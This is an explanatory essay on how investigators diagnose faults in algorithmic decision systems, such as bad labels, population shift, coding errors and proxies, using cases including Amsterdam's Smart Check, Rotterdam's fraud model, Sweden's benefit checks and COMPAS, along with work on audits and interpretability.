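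The new version still produces many false alarms. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that developed within the next 12 hours. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

The measure of success is also still partly circular. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so the measure misses sepsis that doctors never treated. An alert might also prompt a doctor to order both, which would help the patient meet the definition of a case. Sepsis rates did not change at the four sites when the new version arrived, which makes this second problem less likely.

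### A changed population: Amsterdam's Smart Check

The sepsis model's accuracy varied between hospitals. A model can also fail in the city that built it if the people in its training data differ from those it is used to assess.

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to screen welfare applications. Caseworkers were sending suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people at home, but more than half of those investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that found real errors. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city consulted outside experts, ran bias tests and eventually disclosed several versions of the model to journalists.

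Smart Check was designed to be readable. It used an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up contributions from its inputs and lets a person inspect those contributions. It had 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It was trained on about 3,400 past investigations, labelled by whether each case had been "investigation-worthy". According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

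The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the share of all people in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. By this measure, people without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14 per cent more likely than women.

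The result depended on the choice of measure. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group flagged by mistake | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flagged people who were mistakes | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants as a group faced more unnecessary investigations, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city chose to equalise the middle row because it wanted to spread unnecessary investigations evenly.

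To do this, it reweighted the training data. It gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality who merited investigation and to those with a non-Western nationality who did not, and less weight to the rest. On past data, the retrained model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. In the city's internal tests, it also appeared 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. After the correction, however, the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened.

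In 2023 the city tried the retrained model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that warranted it. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

Accounts differ on how the pilot was designed. The Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two. *Researchworthiness*, the pilot's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, says the model labelled each application and an investigator then checked the label. The register entry says the pilot ran from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to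 August. If nobody screened the same applications without the model, the comparison with caseworkers relied on figures from a different period.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The project team had wanted about another year to refine it. The city estimated that the work had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. Caseworkers took over the screening again. According to the city's own analysis, they also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often.

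One part of the failure looks like a plain mismatch between populations. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of the people they dealt with. If $\pi$ is the share of worthy cases in training and $\pi'$ the share in use, a well-calibrated training score $p$ corresponds to a new probability $p'$, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

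Smart Check flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. With $\pi=0.5$ and $\pi'=0.07$, a person at that threshold has about a 9 per cent chance of being worth investigating, not 56 per cent. This assumes that cases worth investigating look the same in both populations, that cases not worth investigating do too, and that the caseworkers' 7 per cent is the true rate. Still, the calculation shows how the model could flag far too many people without any change to its formula. Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was probably too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

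A higher threshold would not explain why the bias reversed. The applicants in 2023 may have differed from earlier ones in ways that made the correction too strong. The investigators who decided which flags were mistakes may also have been harder on some groups, which would be a fault in the label. If they found problems with non-Dutch applicants more readily, more of the flags on Dutch applicants would count as wrong, much as in the caseworkers' figures.

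Chance could also explain at least the gap between men and women. Suppose the pilot had 800 of each, and the model wrongly flagged 13.5 per cent of the men and 16.5 per cent of the women. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least that large would still occur nearly one time in ten.

To test the first explanation, an investigator could weight the old records so that their mix of assets, addresses and earlier benefits matched the pilot's. If the corrected model then wrongly flagged more Dutch applicants in the old records too, the new mix of applicants would explain the reversal. If it still treated the groups alike, she would look at how investigators had judged the cases.

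The journalists could not do this themselves. They had the code, a readable model, and counts of right and wrong flags for each group, but data protection law prevented the city from giving them individual records. The city ran their tests and returned totals, but it could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, including the original split between training and test cases. Lighthouse Reports had more access to the model than outsiders usually get, but still found it difficult to say what caused the decline.

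### Errors in code and data: Arkansas and Idaho

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of help at home each disabled person on Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, got each week. The state then gave this decision to an algorithm, which sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment and gave each group a fixed number of weekly hours. Many people lost hours although their health had not improved, and Legal Aid of Arkansas sued.

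The lawsuit revealed two errors, according to a 2018 report in The Verge. The software vendor had used a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes problems. The program also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, so hundreds of people were given the wrong number of hours, mostly too few.

A coding error would be hard to tell apart from a bad label by outcomes alone, because people with cerebral palsy would get too little care in either case. But a coding error, unlike a bad label, makes the result disagree with the written rule. Someone can check for this by taking one person's answers, working through the rule by hand and comparing the hours. If the rule puts her in a group that gets 40 hours and the software gives her 32, the program or its inputs must be wrong, whether or not the rule is a good one.

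That comparison requires the state to disclose the person's recorded answers, the full sorting rule and the result. Finding the line of code responsible also requires the program, or testimony from someone who knows it. An investigator who can query the system could partly check it by entering details for two invented people, identical except that one has cerebral palsy, and seeing whether their hours differ as the rule requires.

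In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld an order against the new system because the state had not given the public proper notice of the rule, so the courts did not need to decide whether the algorithm was accurate.

Idaho's formula for setting Medicaid budgets for adults with developmental disabilities was faulty before anyone ran the software. After some budgets fell sharply, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho sued. The state called the formula a trade secret, but a federal court ordered the state to disclose it. In a 2017 account of the case, the ACLU said the state had derived the formula from historical records with so many gaps and errors that officials discarded about two thirds of them. The court ruled in *K.W. v. Armstrong* in 2016 that the budget tool was arbitrary and violated people's right to due process.

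Recalculating one person's budget would not have revealed this fault, because a correct program and a careful clerk would get the same wrong answer from the formula. The lawyers' experts had to see how the state had built the formula, including which records the state left out. For example, if people with incomplete files tend to have more complicated lives, a formula based on complete files may set their budgets too low.

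Both systems used rules simple enough for a person to follow, but the people affected could not check them because they did not have the rules or the records behind them.

### Need against benefit

A system can have an accurate score, a sound label, a stable population and correct code, and still choose the wrong people, because the people in greatest need are not always the ones a service helps most. The table shows a made-up programme that tries to keep patients out of hospital.

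| Patients | Admitted without the programme | Admitted with it | Admissions prevented per 100 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 60% | 57% | 3 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| Low risk | 10% | 9% | 1 |

If the system predicted risk perfectly, all the places would go to high-risk patients, which would prevent 3 admissions per 100 places. Giving them to medium-risk patients would prevent 12. Perhaps the sickest patients are too ill for extra appointments to make much difference.

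In the school example, $Y(0)$ was the outcome without help. Let $Y(1)$ be the outcome with help. If the outcome is something bad, such as an admission, a ranking by need uses $E[Y(0)\mid X]$ and a ranking by benefit uses $E[Y(0)-Y(1)\mid X]$. Liu and colleagues point out that a ranking by need leaves out $Y(1)$. It prevents the most bad outcomes only if the people at highest risk are also the people the service helps most.

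Sometimes a prediction is enough to make a decision. Liu and colleagues borrow the example of a person deciding whether to take an umbrella, who only needs a forecast because the umbrella works whenever it rains. A programme in Los Angeles that offers cash to people likely to become homeless may be similar, if the cash is so effective that differences between recipients hardly matter. A doctor choosing a drug also needs to know whom it will help, because it may help one patient and not another who is just as ill.

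One US unemployment scheme scored claimants from 1 to 20 by how long they would probably stay on benefits, and required those with high scores to attend employment and training services. In 2003 Black and colleagues built a model that predicted the length of claims better than earlier models in other states. But Liu and colleagues report that the predicted length of a claim was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. More accurate predictions would therefore have done little to direct the services to the people who gained most from them.

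The evidence from Cook County, Illinois, is more mixed. For a time, the county used risk scores to recommend which defendants should await trial under electronic monitoring. Liu and colleagues estimate that monitoring reduced missed court dates somewhat more among riskier defendants, so within a racial group, risk was a reasonable guide to benefit. But the estimated effects were larger for White non-Hispanic defendants than for Black or White Hispanic defendants. With a single risk threshold for everyone, some defendants the county recommended for monitoring would probably have benefited less from it than some it did not recommend. The estimates come from past decisions, and Liu and colleagues do not think they are strong enough to settle policy.

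Past decisions are a weak basis for this comparison because staff may have chosen people for reasons they did not record. A disappointing overall result also does not show which fault caused it. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for predicting school dropout suggested that the system had little or no effect on students. The schools may have offered help that did not work for the students with the highest scores, or they may not have acted on the scores.

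To distinguish these possibilities, the institution can offer the service by lottery to some people at every level of the score, then compare their outcomes with those of people at the same level who were not offered it. If the effect rises with the score, ranking by risk is reasonable. If it peaks in the middle, as in the made-up programme, the institution is giving places to the wrong people. It should also record who took up the offer, because a service that nobody attends will appear to have no effect at any level.

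This kind of experiment needs many participants. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall from 30 to 18 per cent among medium-risk patients, the programme would need about 200 patients with a place and 200 without. To show that medium-risk patients benefit more than high-risk ones, it would need about 800 with a place and 800 without at each risk level. If a service has fewer places than eligible people, allocating the places by lottery need not reduce the number of people it helps.

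Access to the model does not help with any of this, because the formula shows how the software estimates risk but not what the service would change.

An institution may still have good reasons to put the neediest first. Liu and colleagues agree that this can match people's sense of who deserves help, and that risk is much easier to estimate than benefit. In the made-up programme, serving the sickest patients means 9 more admissions per 100 places. Some people would accept those extra admissions, and an experiment would at least let them know how many there were.

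## What can be diagnosed without seeing inside the model?

Most of the tests that distinguish a bad label from other faults don't require reading the model's formula. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue more generally that an investigator can trace discrimination through a model nobody can read, as long as its makers kept records of how they built it. They have in mind American courts and screening decisions such as hiring and bail, but the reasoning applies to most models trained on past records. It is harder to apply in practice, because investigators have seldom obtained all the records it requires.

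### The argument from recorded choices

Kleinberg and colleagues separate two programs that people often treat as one. The screener takes one applicant's details and returns a prediction. The trainer takes records of past employees and produces the screener. The screener follows from what its designers gave the trainer: an outcome to predict, a list of candidate inputs, and a training procedure, which includes the choice of past cases. Within those limits, the weight each input gets depends on the data. If left-handed police officers have performed as well as right-handed ones, training will give handedness no weight, whatever the programmer thinks of left-handed people.

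The next premise is that a company can store its choices of label, inputs and data set as files and hand them over. A manager who turned down a female applicant, by contrast, may lie about his reasons or not know them.

Someone else can then retrain the model with one choice changed. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a data-entry firm that measures output by hours at work instead of the amount of data entered, which may count against women with more duties at home. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and the firm's model gives women 30 of every 100 offers. An investigator retrains it on the amount of data entered, and women get 38. She then adds a typing test to the inputs, and they get 43. Women were originally 20 offers short of an equal split. The output measure accounts for 8 of those offers and the missing typing test for 5. The other 7 come from the choice of past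 cases or from differences among the applicants. These amounts can depend on which change she makes first, but she has found a large source of the gap without looking inside the model.

Rerunning the training can also expose sabotage. If a firm secretly deducts points from women, an outsider who trains on the same outcome, inputs and data should get noticeably more accurate predictions than the firm's. This comparison might miss a small penalty, which would reduce accuracy only slightly. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest feeding the trainer invented records in which Black applicants are the more productive group. If the resulting screener still strongly favours White applicants, someone has probably tampered with the trainer.

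Investigators can also use the records to check the firm's stated reasons for choosing a label. A firm may claim that it predicts attendance because it values attendance most, but years of performance reviews and promotions may show that it rewarded sales.

Kleinberg and colleagues go further and argue that no one can tell, even in principle, what an algorithm will do by reading its code, so an investigator has to run it. They rely on a theorem about programs in general. The claim is too strong for the simplest models, such as a points table that anyone can work through by hand, but it is fair for large ones.

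More seriously, an investigator can retrain only on recorded outcomes. If the data-entry firm's only other label is ratings by supervisors who share its prejudice, the method may attribute the whole gap to other causes.

### What a regulator would need to see

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, put a version of this argument into a mathematical model. A regulator oversees many firms, some of which discriminate. Each firm ranks applicants by

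$$\lambda_g\,\theta(w),$$

where $\theta(w)$ is the expected productivity of an applicant with characteristics $w$, and $\lambda_g$ is the weight the firm gives to the applicant's group. A fair firm uses a weight of 1 for everyone. A discriminating firm might use 0.8 for a disadvantaged group, so that an applicant from that group with an expected productivity of 10 ranks level with someone else at 8.

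If the regulator bans the use of group membership, the discriminating firm can look for other characteristics that correlate with it. Suppose its rule deducts points for living more than ten miles away. Distance may predict lateness, or it may just screen out Black applicants, and a regulator who sees only the rule cannot tell which. In the model, disclosing the rule alone leaves her no better off than when human managers made the decisions, and some discrimination remains. If firms must also disclose their data and training procedure, she can check whether distance predicts productivity and allow only the characteristics that do, which reduces discrimination to zero.

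This result counts somewhat against the view that diagnosis needs a readable model, because the regulator can see the whole rule and still doesn't know why it includes distance. But it relies on the strong assumptions that the regulator learns exactly which characteristics predict productivity, as if she had unlimited data, and that applicants with the same predictive characteristics are equally productive on average, whatever their group.

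Rambachan and colleagues' model also assumes that everyone agrees on which outcome matters. They cite the health-spending algorithm as a case where people disagreed about the outcome, and they leave such cases to future research. Their model therefore supports disclosing data when the dispute is over inputs, but it does not show that disclosure would expose a bad label.

### Can anyone rerun the choices?

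Kleinberg and colleagues admit that the records often don't exist. Operators retrain search engines and advertising systems so often that they may not store enough to reconstruct any one version. Vendors also resist disclosure to protect their products. Kleinberg and colleagues are therefore describing what investigators could do if the law required firms to keep and share the necessary records.

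The history of slower systems can get lost too. Amsterdam also had trouble reproducing its own results for the reweighted Smart Check model. The rerun figures differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain, though Lighthouse Reports found that the results were substantively the same. Rotterdam retrained its welfare-fraud model every year. According to Lighthouse Reports, about 70 per cent of the variables were the same in the 2017–18 and 2020–21 versions, so an audit of the later version is an imperfect guide to why the city investigated someone in 2018. Rotterdam's data also listed many people's language as code 0, and the city admitted that it did not know what 0 meant.

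Even a perfect rerun of the training reproduces only the trained model, not errors introduced when the model is used. In Allegheny County, the database queries that returned zeros affected the scores workers saw but not the models' design, so retraining would have given an investigator the models the designers intended. She could have caught the fault by comparing the rerun's scores with those in the case files. Small differences would not prove much, because many training methods involve random choices.

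### Outcomes without a model: Sweden

Sweden's social insurance agency used a model to choose which claims for temporary parental benefit to investigate. The benefit pays parents who stay home with a sick child. For three years the agency refused requests for information from Lighthouse Reports, which worked with the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet. The journalists eventually got data from a supervisory body that had examined the model for a 2018 report.

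The data covered 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017 and showed whether it found a mistake in each person's application. The model had picked 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The journalists did not have the model's code or a list of its inputs.

The random sample was the most useful part because it showed how often applicants in general made mistakes. Women in the sample made no more mistakes than men, but the model selected women more than 1.5 times as often. In the table, a ratio of 1 means that the groups were treated equally.

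| Comparison | Ratio of selection rates | Ratio of wrongful flags among people with no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Women to men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 |
| Foreign to Swedish background | almost 2.5 | 2.4 |
| No university degree to degree | over 3.3 | over 3 |
| Below to above median income | 3.0 | over 3 |

These gaps are large, but they don't show whether the model overestimated women's risk. It flagged only about one applicant in 190, and women could make mistakes as often as men on average and still be more common among the riskiest applicants. The results of the investigations are consistent with this, since flagged men had made mistakes only 1.08 times as often as flagged women. Flagged people with a foreign background had made mistakes more often than flagged people with a Swedish background.

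The model might equally have learned the bias from past investigations that concentrated on women, or from an input correlated with being a woman. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that, because it had no access to the model, it does not know how or why the bias arose.

More records would also have helped. With a score for everyone in the random sample, the journalists could have checked whether women and men with the same score made mistakes equally often. With the training label, they could have checked whether the model had learned to find mistakes or fraud. The outcome data recorded only mistakes, although the highest scorers went to investigators who look for deliberate cheating. If the training label also recorded only mistakes, parents who misunderstood the form would have counted as examples of what the model should find.

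The records were enough to test the agency's own fairness procedure, which it had designed after the supervisory report. The first step compares a group's share of the people the model selects with its share of a random sample. A group fails if its share doubles, halves or changes by more than 30 percentage points. Men made up 44 per cent of the random sample, so they would still pass if they made up just over 22 per cent of those selected, which is about three and a half women for every man. Only groups that fail the first step go on to the second, which checks how often the model's selections are right. People with higher education were the only group to fail the first step, and they passed the second, so the procedure would have let the model go into use.

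Sweden's data protection authority began an inspection in June 2025. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that the welfare agency stopped using the model during the inspection, and that the data protection authority closed the case because the risks had ended. The agency said it had stopped to assess whether the model complied with new European AI rules. Evidence of unequal treatment had helped prompt the inspection, but the public still did not learn what had caused the unequal treatment.

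### Scores without the formula: COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It gives scores from 1 to 10 based on more than 100 factors, including age, sex and criminal history but not race, according to Corbett-Davies (2016). Many of the inputs come from a questionnaire that defendants answer when they are booked into jail.

Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, describe how the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with what defendants did over the next two years. COMPAS correctly predicted reoffending 61 per cent of the time, but violent reoffending only 20 per cent of the time. After controlling for prior crimes, later reoffending, age and gender, ProPublica found that Black defendants were 77 per cent more likely than White defendants to get a higher score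 for violent reoffending (quoted in mathbabe, *propublica report recidivism risk models are racist*, 2016). Northpointe, which made COMPAS, rejected the results and ProPublica's way of measuring bias.

Controlling for age works only if the assumed relationship between age and the score has the right shape. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) partly reverse-engineered COMPAS and argued that its score depends nonlinearly on age, whereas ProPublica's analysis had assumed a linear relationship. When they subtracted a nonlinear age effect, they found that the score did not necessarily depend on race.

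A regression that assumes the wrong shape for the relationship between age and score can show a race effect that doesn't exist. Suppose a score depends only on age, with 9 points at age 20 and 3 points at both 40 and 60. Of 100 Black defendants, half are 20 and half are 40. Of 200 White defendants, half are 40 and half are 60. An analyst runs a standard regression with race and a straight line for age. The fitted line falls by 2 points every 20 years, which is too shallow for the young and too steep for the old. As a result, the estimated race effect is 1 extra point for Black defendants compared with White defendants of the same age, even though everyone scores 3 at age 40, the only age the groups share.

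ProPublica could still be right about COMPAS. Rudin and colleagues also lacked the formula, so they had to guess the age curve, and they conclude only that the score need not depend on race. Without the formula, neither side could establish whether inputs linked to race raised Black defendants' scores or whether the score rose steeply for young defendants in a sample where the racial groups differed in age. Anyone with the formula could have seen the age effect directly. Every defendant's full answers and scores would probably have been nearly as useful, because an investigator could have estimated the formula from them.

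Rudin and colleagues also found many defendants with long criminal histories and low scores, which they took as a sign of frequent errors in the data. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a commentary on their work, mentions a Mr Rodríguez, whom a parole board turned down after a similar error. Comparing thousands of scores with later arrests will not reveal an error in one man's data; to find it, he needs his own inputs and a way to recalculate the score.

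Disclosing the COMPAS formula would have resolved much of the argument about how it treats age and race, but not whether arrest is a fair measure of offending, because that depends on what police do in Memphis or Nashville.

### A model without outcomes: Rotterdam

Journalists seldom get a system's formula. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes more than 100 information requests across a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities the journalists contacted, only Rotterdam would share its code. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud, and each year it investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked.

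According to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, an early disclosure of some code without training data allowed only a partial audit. The city later handed over the model file. Citing privacy, it refused to release the training data and sent charts of each variable instead. The charts' source code turned out to contain the real records, without names or fraud labels.

The model used 315 inputs and combined 500 decision trees of up to nine questions each, so nobody could follow it by reading it. To measure the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the training data, one with everybody listed as a man and the other with everybody listed as a woman, and scored both. Women were 1.25 times as likely to exceed the high-risk threshold.

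These tests separated influences that the raw scores mixed together. Women's real scores were on average only 0.01 higher than men's, but changing gender alone raised the average by almost 0.02. Other differences between the women and men in the data had therefore offset about half the effect. For parenthood, the raw scores overstated the effect. Parents were almost 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data as a whole, but when the journalists set everyone's number of children to one and changed nothing else, the share above the threshold rose only slightly. Most of the parents' disadvantage came from characteristics associated with having children, such as having been in a relationship.

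Age had the largest effect, moving the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. One possible cause is that the training data included only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880. The model may therefore have treated a quirk of a few young people as a general pattern. That cannot be the whole explanation, because scores also fell with age among older people.

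The city had also trained the model on people it had chosen to investigate, some after anonymous tips and others in themed investigations, such as one of all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21 per cent of a random sample of recipients.

The journalists knew what raised a score, but without the fraud labels they could not check whether young people or women really broke the rules more often, or whether the model was less accurate for them. In Sweden they had the opposite problem.

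| System | Records and access | What investigators could show | What they could not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden's benefit checks | Selections and outcomes, including a random sample | Which groups the model selected and wrongly flagged more often | Why the groups differed |
| COMPAS | Scores, some inputs, later offences | How scores compared with reoffending | Whether race affected the score once the other inputs were held fixed |
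| Rotterdam's fraud model | Code, model file, training data without labels | Which inputs raised a score, and who was missing from the data | Whether the higher scores were mistaken |

The researchers who examined the health-spending algorithm found the cause without the formula, using inputs, scores, the label and later outcomes for the same people. Rotterdam's model file was useful mainly because the journalists could run it as often as they liked. They would have got the same gender result if the city had scored invented cases for them. The finding about young people came from the training data, and the documents alone were enough to show that the "fraud" label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating.

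### Changing one input at a time

Submitting the same case twice with one detail changed is the basic query audit. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, turns it into a procedure for hiring software. The auditor lists protected attributes, such as sex and race, and inputs that closely track them. For each applicant $x$, she creates a copy, $x'$, in which every listed input has the value typical of the advantaged group, and calculates

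$$\Delta(x)=s(x)-s(x'),$$

where $s$ is the score. If an applicant scores 57, her copy scores 63 and the threshold is 60, the listed inputs cost her the interview.

In a test on census records, the size of this shift predicted which decisions would change with an AUROC of 0.963, compared with 0.672 for flagging people by group alone. Reviewing 5 per cent of the decisions found 55 per cent of the people harmed. But Barach counts a person as harmed if the same change of inputs would have reversed her rejection, so these figures measure how efficiently the method finds harm by that definition. Correcting the flagged decisions narrowed the gap between groups, but not enough to meet the legal standard, because supposedly neutral inputs also carried information about group membership.

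An auditor can't vary a proxy she hasn't thought of. In Rotterdam, people with weak Dutch were less likely to have a caseworker's comment in fields such as "attitude", and in one of the journalists' test profiles the missing comments slightly raised the score. Few auditors would think to test an empty comment field. The journalists found the link by checking which inputs were correlated in the training data. Changing inputs can also produce implausible people, such as a man over 60 with several decades' less work history than his age implies, and a model's score for such a person may mean little.

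A query audit is worse at finding a bad label. The health-spending algorithm would have passed such an audit, because it did not use race and gave identical scores to patients with identical insurance claims. An auditor could find its fault only by looking at the patients' health.

### Answers meant only for the auditor

Query audits also assume that the software treats the auditor like any other user. An operator who can recognise the auditor's queries can answer them with a fairer model and keep the old one for the public. Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues showed in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) that an auditor should not rely on a public data set to judge whether the answers are plausible, because the operator can use the same data to prepare convincing ones. An auditor with knowledge that the operator lacks can limit how much unfairness the operator hides, but some can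 still go undetected.

An auditor with record access can also protect herself by resubmitting several hundred old cases, without saying where they came from, and comparing the new scores with those in the files. If a woman who scored 57 last year now gets 63 from what is supposedly the same model, the operator has to explain the difference. This check works only if the files hold the original inputs and the operator didn't control which files the auditor saw. In Amsterdam, Lighthouse Reports had to accept the totals the city sent, and acknowledged that the city could in theory have invented them, though nothing suggested that it had.

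### How much access should auditors get?

Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors should not rely on queries alone. They want auditors to be able to inspect a model's internal workings, which allows stronger attempts to make it fail and closer study of how it produces its outputs. They also want access to its training data, code, documentation and internal test results, among other materials. The case for inspecting internals is strongest for general-purpose AI systems, where auditors can test only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and a rare failure may be dangerous. For a welfare or hospital score, access to these other materials probably matters more, and they overlap heavily with the records that Kleinberg and colleagues would have firms keep.

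In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) treat query access as the minimum for an audit. They compare an audit to a statistical test of a specific claim, and suggest that the claim should determine what further access the auditor gets. Queries are enough to test whether Rotterdam's model scored women above otherwise identical men. To test whether it scored young people too high, an auditor needs the results of investigations into a random sample of young people. A copy of the model's 500 decision trees would not replace those results.

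## Do explanations of a model's predictions reveal a bad target?

Nobody could follow the 500 decision trees in Rotterdam's fraud model by reading them. Some researchers argue that people could catch a badly chosen target if they had a readable model, or at least a good explanation of an unreadable one. On this view, catching such targets is a large part of the purpose of interpretability.

### The case for reading the model

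Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observes that people ask for interpretability when a model's formal objective doesn't match the real consequences of using it. For example, a company may want its hiring software to be ethical and lawful as well as accurate. Held-out records are enough to test how accurately the software predicts the label, but the company can't easily write ethics and legality into an objective function, so it wants someone to examine how the software decides.

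In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) trace the need for interpretability to an incomplete statement of the problem, which they distinguish from uncertainty. A statistician can calculate how uncertain a small sample makes an estimate, but not how much error comes from a goal the designers left out.

One of their examples is a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control and ignores whether patients will keep taking the drug. Suppose drug A lowers cholesterol by 50 points in people who take it, but half of patients stop taking it. Drug B lowers it by 35 points, and nine in ten patients keep taking it. Across everyone who gets a prescription, A lowers cholesterol by an average of 25 points and B by 31.5. A system that learned only from patients who took every pill would recommend A. A doctor who read its rule could notice that it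 contained nothing about side effects or the number of pills a day, and ask why.

The best-known real example involves models built to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could decide whom to treat safely at home. Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that a neural network made the most accurate predictions, while another method, trained on the same records, produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. As Lipton recounts, patients with asthma had survived more often because hospitals treated them more aggressively. The team decided not to use the neural network, which could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

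The target was faulty in the same way as in the tutoring example. A hospital that used the score to decide which patients to send home would have discharged some of those who most needed to stay.

Outcome data would have been little help here. The model was accurate on held-out records, and if every patient with asthma got intensive care, the records contain no asthma patients who went without it. A doctor who read the rule could see the problem immediately. This is a point in favour of readable models, and it fits Tal's view that someone with clinical judgement can find clues in a transparent model about what skewed the data.

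An investigator with query access could have found the same pattern in the neural network by submitting one patient twice, with and without asthma, but only if she had thought to test asthma. A doctor reading a short list of rules can see every pattern the model uses, including those she would never have thought to test.

However, a surprising pattern isn't always a fault. Lipton notes that a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. If it leaves out age, vaccination may appear to raise the risk because older people get vaccinated more often. He also doubts that any type of model is inherently readable, since a long enough list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

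### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, who also worked on the COMPAS age analysis, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that institutions should use models people can read, rather than add explanations to models they can't.

Rudin argues that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful columns, such as age or number of past arrests, contrary to the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms varied in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed data set. The team gained much more by reading the results, which led it to correct problems in the data and exposed false assumptions about how the data had arisen. This is evidence that reading a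 model can help people find the kinds of fault that make a label misleading. However, it comes from one project, and the team also had the data and could change it.

Rudin suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, governments could ban black boxes wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would make sellers of black boxes report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a strict version of the ban, in which the institution must prove that no similarly accurate interpretable model exists, and predicts that black boxes would rarely, if ever, meet this requirement.

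Some of the benefits Rudin describes are hard to dispute. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who could read the formula would see the omission and allow for it.

Simple models also leave less room for clerical errors. Rudin counts more than 130 factors in COMPAS. If clerks get 1 per cent of entries wrong, independently, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is

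$$1-0.99^{130}\approx 73\%.$$

With three entries it is about 3 per cent.

### What a feature attribution contains

Most institutions that use complex models have not replaced them, and rely on post-hoc explanations instead. A small example shows what such an explanation can reveal about a target. Suppose a hospital ranks patients for extra care with the formula

$$\text{predicted cost}=1{,}000+0.8\times\text{past cost}+500\times\text{conditions}.$$

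The average patient cost $6,000 last year and has 2 conditions, so the average prediction is $6,800. One patient cost $4,000 and has 4 conditions, and her prediction is $6,200. For a formula like this, a standard feature attribution multiplies each weight by the patient's distance from the average:

| Input | Calculation | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Past cost | 0.8 × (4,000 − 6,000) | −$1,600 |
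| Conditions | 500 × (4 − 2) | +$1,000 |

Together the two amounts take the prediction from $6,800 to $6,200. The attribution is perfectly faithful to the model.

Suppose an insurer uses the same formula for the same patients to decide how much money to set aside for next year's bills. The insurer wants to predict cost, so cost is a suitable label. The attribution for this patient is still −$1,600 and +$1,000, so the insurer gets the same explanation as the hospital, even though only the hospital has a bad target.

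A better attribution method would not change this. The method computes an attribution from the model, the person's features and a group to compare her with, so the target, $Y^*$, doesn't enter the calculation. An explanation describes how the model arrives at its prediction of the label, but whether the label is the right one depends on what the institution wants to know.

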